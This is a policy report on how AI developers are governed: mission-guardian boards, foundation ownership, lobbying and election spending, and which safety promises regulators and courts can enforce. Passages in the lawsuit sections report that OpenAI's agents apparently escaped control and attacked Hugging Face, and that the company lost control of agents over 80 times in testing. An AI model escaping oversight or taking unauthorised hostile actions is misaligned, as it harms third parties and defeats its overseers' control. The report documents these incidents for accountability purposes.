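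The evidence for double trouble is thin. Fried and Reiter found only three companies whose guardians could override investors and had a mission sharply at odds with profit, and only two of these had no kill switch. Both had a meltdown, but even if such arrangements had only a one-in-three chance of collapsing, two out of two would collapse one time in nine. The two cases also include some 20 years at Ben & Jerry's without a public crisis. The directors may have won some private arguments in that time, but nobody has counted them. Fried and Reiter concede that guardians might work well elsewhere, even indefinitely.

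Whether the guardians harmed their own missions depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the Ben & Jerry's directors had done nothing, the Israeli partner would probably have kept its licence and the ice cream would have stayed on sale. By acting, they lost the chance to refuse a later renewal, but they also drew worldwide attention to their cause, which they may have valued more than the licence. The founders of Anthropic had already left OpenAI in 2020 without a boardroom crisis, so more safety researchers might have left even if OpenAI's directors had never acted.

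The harm to investors is uncertain too. Unilever's shares also fell in January 2022 after investors learned that it had tried to buy GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business for £50 billion, a bid unrelated to its ice cream business. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. He may have heard one side of that dispute in more detail than the other, though that is no reason to dismiss his argument.

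Double trouble is still a real risk, and a warning about tactics as much as structure. In both cases the guardians took a drastic public step without securing the cooperation they needed. Anthropic's trustees would face the same difficulty if they replaced several directors during a dispute over a launch.

Fried and Reiter add that guardians at one or two companies will not do society much good, because unguarded rivals will take any profitable opportunity a guarded company gives up. This is less true if the guarded company has a long lead, since it could delay a dangerous model for months before anyone else could build one.

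### Foundations that own companies

Foundations control hundreds of companies, many of them Danish, and some of these companies also have outside shareholders. Fried and Reiter discuss two well-known examples, Hershey and Novo Nordisk, but do not count them as precedents because each company's guardians and investors mostly want the same thing. A trust controls Hershey, the chocolate company, for the benefit of a school for disadvantaged children. The school needs money, so the trust wants Hershey to be profitable. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk, which makes diabetes and obesity drugs, and spends the dividends on science and humanitarian work.

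Even so, these guardians have sometimes used their power forcefully. In 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation thought the drug company's board was responding too slowly to falling sales growth and a collapsing share price. The chairman and six other directors left after they and the foundation could not agree on how many new directors the board needed, and the head of the foundation took over as chairman. The foundation held about three-quarters of the votes with just over a quarter of the shares. So a foundation can overrule a board quickly, at least when it has the votes and wants better business results.

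Hershey shows that interests can diverge even there. In 2002 the trustees tried to sell the company so that the school's wealth would not depend on a single business. The share price jumped, but residents of Hershey feared job losses, Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to block the sale, and the trustees gave up. The legal scholars Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated that stopping the sale cost about $2.7 billion in value. Public officials, who depended on voters, protected the town at the expense of the school and the investors.

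Research on larger numbers of companies is more encouraging than these stories. The Danish economist Steen Thomsen and his colleagues have found that foundation-owned companies perform about as well as others, borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer. They also seem to pay better and keep their staff for longer. This is evidence against the fear that companies without profit-seeking owners will become lazy or wasteful. But the results may partly reflect the fact that founders are more likely to leave a sturdy company to a foundation than a failing one.

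Henry Hansmann studied Danish foundations with Thomsen. They found that the foundations' companies did better when there was more "managerial distance" between the foundation and the business, for example when different people sat on the two boards. One explanation is that a separate foundation board can judge the managers as an owner would, instead of judging its own decisions. By this measure, Anthropic's trust is better designed than the OpenAI Foundation, whose board overlaps with the company's.

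The Danish research measures profit, survival and treatment of staff. It does not test whether a foundation will make a company give up a profitable product to protect people outside the company, which a trust overseeing an AI developer might have to do. Most industrial foundations list the company's survival among their purposes, so they rarely face that choice. The research makes it plausible that a trust could own or oversee a successful AI company for a long time, but it provides little evidence about how the trust would act in a dispute over safety.

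### Developers without a guardian

DeepMind's founders sought independent oversight of their company after they had sold it. Google bought the London laboratory in 2014 and agreed to set up an ethics board, but never disclosed its members. For several years the founders negotiated for a more independent legal structure, of the kind nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks that year.

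The founders had little to bargain with. Google owned DeepMind outright and paid for its research, and in 2019 its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. The founders could have resigned, but they would have left behind the computers, the models and much of the staff. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory and put Hassabis in charge of the combined group. This gave him influence over far more of Google's work, but Google's executives can take it away.

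OpenAI and Anthropic created their mission guardians before they had raised most of their money, and investors who disliked the terms could decline to invest. Legal 500 cites Anthropic's listing in advising founders who want to keep control to write it into the charter before they sell the first public share. A mission guardian's powers need to be established just as early.

Musk's xAI began in 2023 as a Nevada public benefit corporation, with a duty to consider the public good but no outside body to enforce it. It had dropped that status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. The change became public only in August 2025, when CNBC reported it. Months earlier, Musk's lawyer had described xAI in court as a public benefit corporation, apparently unaware that this had changed. A company can easily drop this status if the same person controls the shares and the board.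 At OpenAI, a comparable change would require the Foundation's agreement and notice to two attorneys general.

Meta has never had a mission guardian for its AI work, and Zuckerberg's votes decide any shareholder proposal. In 2019 about 83% of the votes cast by outside shareholders favoured giving every share one vote, but the proposal failed. Activist shareholders also spent years using Meta's annual meetings to press the company over children's safety. Meta resisted them, and in August 2026 agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety, The Straits Times reported. In late October a lawsuit in Delaware challenged a change to Meta's shares meant to preserve Zuckerberg's control.

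Meta created one independent body, the Oversight Board, which rules on disputes over what people post on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds it through a trust that it cannot simply cancel, and has promised to obey its rulings on individual posts. But Meta chose which questions the board could decide, and on broader policy the board can only make recommendations. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech, and the board later criticised it for making the changes hastily.

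Founder control can allow caution as well as speed. When Zuckerberg delayed Meta's Muse model over safety and security concerns in 2026, he did not have to fear that shareholders would replace him, but they also could not have forced a delay if he had wanted to go ahead.

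## How do AI companies use money to shape the laws that bind them?

A law could force Meta to delay a dangerous model even though its shareholders cannot. It could do the same at OpenAI or Anthropic if their mission guardians yielded to pressure. The companies therefore have a lot to gain from influencing such laws. Nearly all of them say they favour some kind of regulation, so their spending and the bills they have tried to pass, weaken or stop are more informative than their statements.

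### Lobbying budgets

American companies must report their federal lobbying spending every quarter. The table combines first-quarter figures from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) with second-quarter figures from *OpenAI, Anthropic Surge to Record Lobbying Spending Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

| Company | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
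| Meta | $7.1 million | $6.0 million |
| Amazon | $4.4 million | $4.4 million |
| Google | $2.9 million | $3.6 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $2.0 million |
| OpenAI | $1.0 million | $1.2 million |

Meta spent another $5.9 million on lobbying between July and September, the most of any big technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). The chip maker Nvidia spent $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, all records, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

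These sums are small for companies of this size. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) puts Anthropic's lobbying spending in the first half of the year at $3.53 million, or about two cents for every $100 of revenue.

The disclosures leave out most other ways of buying influence, such as election donations, advertising and grants to think tanks. They also cover little of the lobbying in the states, where legislators have written most American AI law. They don't measure access to officials either. Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joined a White House advisory council on AI, as Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) notes.

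Even the lobbying totals are uncertain. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) says that Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, but their filings add up to $5.8 million. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia's use of the tax code's definition of lobbying, while the other two use the lobbying law's definition.

Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that a company's spending also doesn't show which side it took. Anthropic has outspent OpenAI this year and supports several safety laws, although a campaigner told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". OpenAI's third-quarter filing mentions antitrust protection for competitors that share information. Such protection could let developers slow down together, as Amodei proposed in September, or help them avoid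 competing.

In Europe, Meta declares a lobbying budget of more than €10 million a year, Amazon €9 million, Apple €8 million and Microsoft €7 million, according to LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026). These budgets cover lobbying on all subjects, not just AI. The companies report the figures themselves, and the EU has too few staff to check them properly. LobbyControl, which campaigns for tighter lobbying rules, suspects that some large companies report too little. Its ranking leaves out companies that declare less than €1 million.

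### Europe's AI Act

In May 2023, Altman told the US Senate that a government agency should license the most powerful AI models. The same month, he said that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the draft AI Act. He took the remark back within days.

In a 2022 paper sent to EU officials and later obtained by TIME, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its leading model at the time, was not in itself a "high-risk" system, the category with the strictest duties. The text that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default and gave them separate duties. OpenAI said it had commented because policymakers asked it to.

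OpenAI was privately asking for lighter rules while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was becoming famous for requesting strict ones. The company's argument was reasonable, because a general model's risks depend partly on how people use it. Altman's call for licences also concerned models more powerful than GPT-3.

Smaller developers then tried to remove the new duties. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany lobbied their governments, and in November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that makers of general-purpose models should regulate themselves. Cédric O, an adviser to Mistral who held shares in the company, had been France's digital minister until 2022. The final deal in December still kept binding duties and added heavier ones for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, which very few models had reached at the time.

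Companies had another chance to influence the rules in 2025, when the European Commission drafted changes to its digital laws. LobbyControl found that 114 of the 138 attendees at five workshops on the changes came from companies and nine from civil society groups. The resulting law postpones the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Industry wanted a delay, but the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were also late.

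### California's first attempt

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to be able to shut their models down. Developers could also have been sued if a model caused severe harm.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI wrote that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California. It called for federal rules instead, but Congress was not close to passing any.

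Anthropic said in July that it would support the bill only with amendments. It objected to a new state agency and to letting the state sue over poor precautions before any catastrophe had happened. Legislators dropped the agency and narrowed the power to sue. In August Amodei wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but he did not endorse it. Anthropic helped weaken the bill, but it gave the weaker version more support than any of its main competitors except Musk's xAI.

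Musk backed the bill outright, even though it would have covered xAI. That is some evidence that he was sincere, because he had warned about AI for years. But xAI was behind OpenAI, which Musk was suing, and a law that slowed the leaders might have helped it catch up. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 because, he said, it regulated models based on their size and cost, not on how risky their uses were.

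### Narrower laws in California and New York

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it on 29 September. Anthropic said that it and other leading developers already did much of what the law would require, so backing the bill committed the company to little that was new.

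OpenAI did not endorse SB 53. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. That month it also subpoenaed Encode, an advocacy group sponsoring the bill, and asked for its communications about the bill. OpenAI said it was trying to learn whether Musk funded its critics, as part of its legal fight with him. Encode denied taking his money and said the subpoena was meant to intimidate it. Answering a subpoena is a much heavier burden for Encode, which has only a few employees, than for OpenAI.

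New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After industry lobbying, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing most of the text with language close to California's. The version she signed in December dropped the ban and lowered the maximum fines to $3 million for later violations and $1 million for a first, which is about what Anthropic takes in every six and a half minutes at its October 2026 rate.

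OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed New York's final law in December 2025. OpenAI had opposed California's SB 1047 in August 2024, but its shift reflected changes in the bills more than a change in the company. SB 1047 could have made developers pay for a disaster, whereas the laws that passed mostly require them to disclose what they are doing.

### A federal law to override the states

Some companies have also tried to stop states from regulating AI at all. According to Exame, OpenAI asked the Trump administration in March 2025 for relief from state rules in return for cooperating voluntarily with the federal government. Two months later the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Amodei argued against it in the New York Times, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. When a second attempt in Congress failed at the end of the year, Trump ordered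 the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft all favour a broad federal override of state laws, according to Tech Oversight Project's *$653 Million in Campaign Contributions, Armies of Lobbyists* (2026). The group campaigns against large technology companies, but most of the six have said publicly that they want one national rule. They had not persuaded Congress by July 2026, as Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026) reported.

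There is a good case for a single national law, because a model released in California reaches every other state the same day, and complying with 50 different laws would be hardest for small companies. But overriding state laws protects the public only if Congress replaces them with something at least as strong. In September 2026, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and six companies signed the voluntary White House accord (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). If Congress had already overridden state law, developers would have been bound by little besides their own promises.

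### Money in elections

Lobbying budgets are small compared with the money in the November 2026 elections. Much of that money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on an election but may not coordinate with a candidate. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, with more than $100 million. It supports a national AI law and opposes candidates who favour strict state laws.

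Public First Action, run by two former members of Congress, one from each party, formed a rival network that backs candidates who want stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026, about two and a half years of the company's federal lobbying spending at its recent rate. Meta set up its own committees, mainly for state elections, and planned to put $65 million into them, the New York Times reported that month.

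Individuals gave much more than Anthropic did. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz contributed $116 million, mostly to Republicans, and that Brockman and his wife gave $50 million. These totals include donations to political groups other than Leading the Future. Brockman's donations are his own, so they do not prove that OpenAI shared Leading the Future's goals. But he helps run the company, and most of his wealth depends on its value.

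The table lists some of the races in which AI money played a part, with figures from Miller and colleagues and from the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*.

| Candidate | Spending by AI committees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Valerie Foushee, Democrat, North Carolina | Over $1.6 million for her, from a Public First committee | Won her primary |
| Jared Moskowitz, Democrat, Florida | Over $300,000 for him, from Leading the Future | Won |
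| Darline Graham, Republican, South Carolina | $4.8 million for her, from a committee linked to Leading the Future | Lost |
| Laurie Buckhout, Republican, North Carolina | Over $500,000 for her, from Leading the Future | Lost |
| Aaron Flint, Republican, Montana | Over $500,000 for him, from Leading the Future; over $1 million against him, from Guardrails Alliance, a group critical of AI | Lost |
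| Jimmy Gomez, Democrat, California | Over $1 million against him, from Guardrails Alliance | Lost |

Leading the Future lost most of its risky bets, but most of its money went to candidates who were already likely to win, Daily Caller News Foundation reported, citing WIRED. A committee that backs likely winners can achieve a high success rate without changing any result, and can still hope for the winners' gratitude. The losses are also weak evidence of voters' views on AI, because Democrats won both chambers of Congress in a national swing. In exit polls, 56% of voters called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their choice, but many of them were probably thinking about electricity bills or jobs rather than catastrophic risk.

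Alex Bores's run for Congress, months earlier, best shows what the money can do. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's legislature, and Leading the Future chose him as its first target. He lost the Democratic primary. He might have lost anyway, but other legislators considering an AI bill could see that sponsoring one might make them targets too. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, told WIRED that the network was trying to intimidate lawmakers. If that works, some AI bills will never be introduced, and spending reports won't show that effect.

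### Why would a company ask for rules?

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that governments should begin with transparency laws like SB 53 and add stricter rules if the evidence of danger grew. In September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Companies seldom ask for laws that restrict them, and there are at least three explanations for these requests.

AI companies that call for regulation may mean it. A developer that fears both a catastrophe and falling behind has good reason to want a law, because a law would slow its rivals too. A sincere developer would support rules before they became popular, say the same thing in private as in public, and accept some rules that hurt it.

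Critics suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the economist George Stigler's 1971 argument that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The paper adds that capture is especially likely where technology changes fast and companies know far more than officials. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture at the expense of start-ups.

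The accusation is plausible because fixed compliance costs take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If complying with a law costs $10 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.02% of it on compliance, while one with $600 million spends 1.7%. But the actual bills don't fit Sacks's theory well. SB 1047 applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train, and SB 53 reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company that wanted to crush start-ups would have asked for lower thresholds. The theory is more plausible if the targets are rivals that are large enough to be covered but have less money than the leaders, or that let anyone download their models and so cannot withdraw a dangerous one.

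A company may also accept a weak rule to prevent a strong one. Such a company would oppose strict bills, endorse mild ones once they were likely to pass, and ask for a federal law that overrides tougher state laws. OpenAI's record closely matches this pattern. It called for mandatory rules two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, when it faced investigations and strict rules had become more likely. Yet that same month, Brockman backed out of a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future's network. He may have changed his mind about regulation or concluded that the network had become an embarrassment.

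Anthropic's record fits this pattern less well. It campaigned against the ten-year ban on state laws and paid $20 million to opponents of an override, which a company that wanted only weak rules would be unlikely to do. But it also asked for a weaker SB 1047, and has mostly supported laws that require what it already does. It also lobbies for restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which would hold back Chinese competitors more than they would hurt Anthropic.

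Research on regulatory capture doesn't settle which explanation is right. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in 2024 about how companies influence policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 mentioned advocacy and ten mentioned influence over academics. The experts worried mostly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation with the wrong priorities. The study records the experts' beliefs, but doesn't measure whether companies changed any particular law.

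Better data on business influence come from outside AI. Jason and Susan Yackee studied more than 30 American federal rules and almost 1,700 public comments on them from 1994 to 2001. Only comments from business influenced the final rules, and they had more influence when they made up a larger share of the total, though some may simply have been better informed. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the risk of regulatory capture is also a reason to be careful about creating a single powerful regulator, and notes that capture need not involve corruption. But the lobbying against SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act shows that companies can also get their way by keeping rules weak.

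The best evidence of sincerity would be a company's support for a rule that burdens it more than its rivals. Suppose a bill required three months of independent testing for any model above a certain level of capability, and only one company had reached that level. If that company supported the bill, its support would be hard to explain as an attempt to burden competitors or keep the rules weak. Support from a company that was behind would be little evidence of sincerity.

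Drafts and private letters are the next best evidence, since a company that praises a bill in public may privately ask legislators to remove its main penalty. Legislators could help by publishing every amendment a developer requests. Voters, journalists and funders could then compare these amendments with the developer's public statements without filing freedom of information requests, which is how TIME got OpenAI's paper on the AI Act.

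## Which commitments can regulators and courts enforce?

Laws much older than the AI industry make some of a developer's promises enforceable. A public promise does not usually bind a company by itself, because a contract requires each side to give something, and the public gives a developer nothing in return for a promise to pause. But a promise can become enforceable if the company is a charity or a public benefit corporation (PBC), or if it uses the promise to attract customers or investors.

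| Law | Who can sue | What they must prove | What a court can order | Use against frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | State attorneys general | Charitable assets are serving another purpose | Block a deal, remove directors, return assets | California and Delaware used the threat of a suit to obtain OpenAI's 2025 agreements |
| PBC | Shareholders with large enough stakes | Directors failed to balance profit against the mission and other people's interests | Mostly changes to the decision | None known |
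| Consumer protection | Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general | A claim is likely to mislead people | Changes in conduct, penalties, repayment | At least ten states have sued OpenAI |
| Securities | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investors | A false statement mattered to investors; often also intent or recklessness | Damages, penalties | None known over a promise to pause or withhold a model |

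### Charities and benefit corporations

Charity law can govern what an organisation does as well as what it says. It matters mainly for OpenAI, the only frontier developer that a nonprofit controls. Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?* describes a letter in which the attorneys general of California and Delaware told OpenAI's board that its recapitalisation was "subject to review". They also raised chatbots' inappropriate conversations with children, and argued that a charity meant to benefit humanity must first avoid harming it.

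However, nobody can force an attorney general to act, and the state may have its own money at stake. AI attracted $366 billion of venture capital to California in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, still sued OpenAI in November, but for unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance.

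OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware PBCs, but the people a PBC is supposed to benefit cannot sue under PBC law. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company, or $2 million of its stock if it is listed, can enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against other interests. At OpenAI's last completed valuation, a 2% stake would cost about $17 billion. Anthropic's listing made it much easier to sue its directors, since about 17,000 shares would have qualified at the early December price.

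Winning would still be hard, because directors meet the duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and make a decision that some sensible person could approve. A board that read a worrying safety report and launched the model anyway would probably meet it. Under Delaware law, owning the company's shares also does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest, even if those shares are worth billions.

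Shareholders have little reason to sue to enforce a company's mission, because winning may lower the value of their stock. They also need evidence, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company is governed because it doesn't have to publish much.

### Promises to customers

Consumer-protection law lets governments sue a company over misleading claims without proving that it meant to deceive. The FTC asks whether a claim would probably mislead a reasonable customer about something that affects their choices. This standard works best for statements of fact, such as "we monitor every test". It is harder to apply to a promise to pause training, because few people choose a chatbot for that reason. It may also be hard to show that a company deceived anyone if it openly dropped a promise before breaking it.

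California's case against OpenAI is the clearest attempt so far to turn safety assurances into legal liability. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI said it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. The complaint alleges that the company missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before they attacked Hugging Face, and that the company broke its own internal policies. OpenAI had also told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

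The state is also suing the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that is supposed to protect OpenAI's mission. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court had ruled on the claims when the state filed them, and the 80 incidents are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

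California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, plus any profits from the alleged misconduct. OpenAI and its foundation would together owe $400,000 in penalties if a court counted 80 violations, but courts can count each misleading message separately. In 2020, a California judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $344 million for about 275,000 misleading communications about pelvic implants, at $1,250 each. An appeals court later reduced this to $302 million. For OpenAI, an order to change how it tests models could matter more than the penalties.

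Other states' lawsuits deal mainly with ChatGPT's effects on users. Florida sued first, in June 2026. It named Altman personally and asked for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Eight more states followed on 14 October. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reported Arizona's argument that OpenAI had let commercial priorities overshadow its original public-interest mission. The eight states also want courts to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it shows that the models are aligned with human values, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. That would go far beyond correcting a misleading advertisement, and a court may well refuse.

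The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. At the start of October, it had not said whether it had found any violations (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). In October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with some of their marketing, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. It also reportedly plans to question their top executives.

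The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It normally obtains an order against the company and can seek fines if the company violates it. For example, Google agreed to an order over privacy in 2011 and paid $22.5 million the next year to settle charges that it had violated it. One charge was that Google had falsely claimed to follow an advertising industry code. Adopting the code was voluntary, but the FTC could still act on the false claim.

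### Promises to investors

Anthropic's listing exposed its safety statements to lawsuits from public investors. Anyone who buys shares in a public offering can sue if the prospectus contains a false statement that matters to investors, even if the company didn't lie on purpose. But they can recover only losses measured from the offering price, so Anthropic's IPO buyers can't recover anything while its shares trade above the offering price of $83.

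Investors can also sue over later statements, such as a blog post about a new model, but they must then show that the company misled them intentionally or recklessly and that the falsehood caused their loss. The SEC can bring its own cases. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle SEC charges that, after a fatal crash, it had misled investors about the safety of its 737 MAX. Boeing neither admitted nor denied the charges.

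Companies can protect themselves by being vague. Investors sued Goldman Sachs over statements such as "our clients' interests always come first". An appeals court ended their class action in 2023, largely because the statements were so general. By the same logic, an AI company takes less legal risk by writing "we take safety seriously" than by writing "we will not release a model that fails this test".

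A company is also harder to sue for changing its safety policy if it has warned that it might. Once a company has been listed for a while, federal law protects many of its forecasts if specific warnings accompany them. But a warning can be misleading if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. Alphabet paid $350 million in 2024 to settle a suit over its failure to tell investors about a privacy flaw it had already found. An AI developer would run a similar risk if it warned that its models could break out of a test but didn't mention that they already had.

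Securities law protects investors' money, not the public. A developer that told investors it would develop AI as fast as possible, regardless of the danger, could be reckless without deceiving them.

### Laws about safety frameworks

Newer laws deal with safety promises directly. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The EU's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce the most serious risks of their models.

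| Law | Main developers covered | In force | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Models presumed covered above 10²⁵ calculations | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

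SB 53 lets a developer set most of its own rules but makes it illegal to break them. Only the attorney general can seek fines. The developer must review its framework every year and publish any important change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Before it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report on the model's abilities, limits and risks. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

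Mondaq's *California's New Regulations For Developers Of Frontier AI Models* (2025) suggests that the law probably applies to developers outside California that sell there. It also cites a forecast that the number of models above the computing threshold will rise from about 30 by 2027 to more than 200 by the start of 2030.

Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack. One likely reason is that the law generally treats a loss of control as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks this was a mistake. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI also wants stronger safeguards in the law.

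The Midas Project, a watchdog, has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 in a different way. It says OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but did not do so with its latest releases (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). SB 53 was designed to catch this kind of failure, because outsiders can compare the framework with what the company published. But only the attorney general can take such a complaint to court, and he based his November case on other laws.

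Even if California's attorney general enforced SB 53, few developers would delay a profitable model to avoid a $1 million fine. The law's main effect is probably to give journalists, employees and other regulators a document to hold the company to.

The EU's fines are much larger. They can reach 3% of the previous year's revenue, or about 11 days' worth, but that is a smaller share of a fast-growing company's current revenue. Anthropic's maximum fine for 2026 would be about $138 million, which it earns in about 15 hours at its October 2026 rate. The European Commission can also demand documents, test a model itself, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

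A developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by following a code of practice that the EU published in July 2025. Under the code, developers write a safety framework, get outside evaluations in many cases, and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign, but both must still comply with the Act.

RAISE gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Illinois' SB 315 adds independent audits, which would test whether a company follows its published framework.

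### The White House accord

No agency can enforce the White House accord of September 2026, though its four steps resemble the requirements of these laws. They include internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. The accord is not based on a statute and sets no penalty, so a signatory that never hired an auditor would face only embarrassment. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that Trump, when asked whether the accord was binding, said it was "morally" binding.

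A company that falsely advertised that it was following the accord could still face a deception case, as Google did over the advertising code, if the FTC were willing to bring one. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, belongs to a White House AI task force that Engadget describes as more concerned with American leadership in the industry than with regulation.

### Do companies promise less when promises bind?

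If the law penalizes a company only for breaking its written promises, a cautious lawyer will advise it to promise less. SB 53 limits this by listing subjects that a framework must cover, but it doesn't specify how strict the framework must be. A company that says it "will apply appropriate safeguards" is much harder to catch breaking its promise than one that promises to pause at a particular test score.

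An early dispute shows how a company can use loose wording to defend itself. In February 2026 the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its framework required for a model with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also act independently for long periods.

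Anthropic's documents offer some evidence for the effect. In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. This lets it make promises in the voluntary policy that it couldn't be fined for breaking, although lying about either document could still be illegal. Two months later, it removed the voluntary policy's promise to pause and added a safety roadmap, which it described as public goals, not hard commitments.

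That timing fits the theory, but Anthropic gave other reasons for the change. OpenAI had also loosened its framework in April 2025, five months before California passed SB 53. A $1 million fine seems too small to have driven either decision. Lawsuits from states and investors are a larger risk and may have more influence. A better test would be to compare frameworks from before and after California's November 2026 lawsuit, and check whether specific promises became vaguer while companies' practices stayed the same.

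Legislators can reduce the incentive to promise less by setting minimum safety requirements, or by making companies pay for harm regardless of what they promised. In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, Leo Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, favours the second approach. He argues that companies using AI should initially be strictly liable, meaning that victims would not have to prove carelessness. Companies might later earn a defence by showing reliable evidence that their AI was safe.

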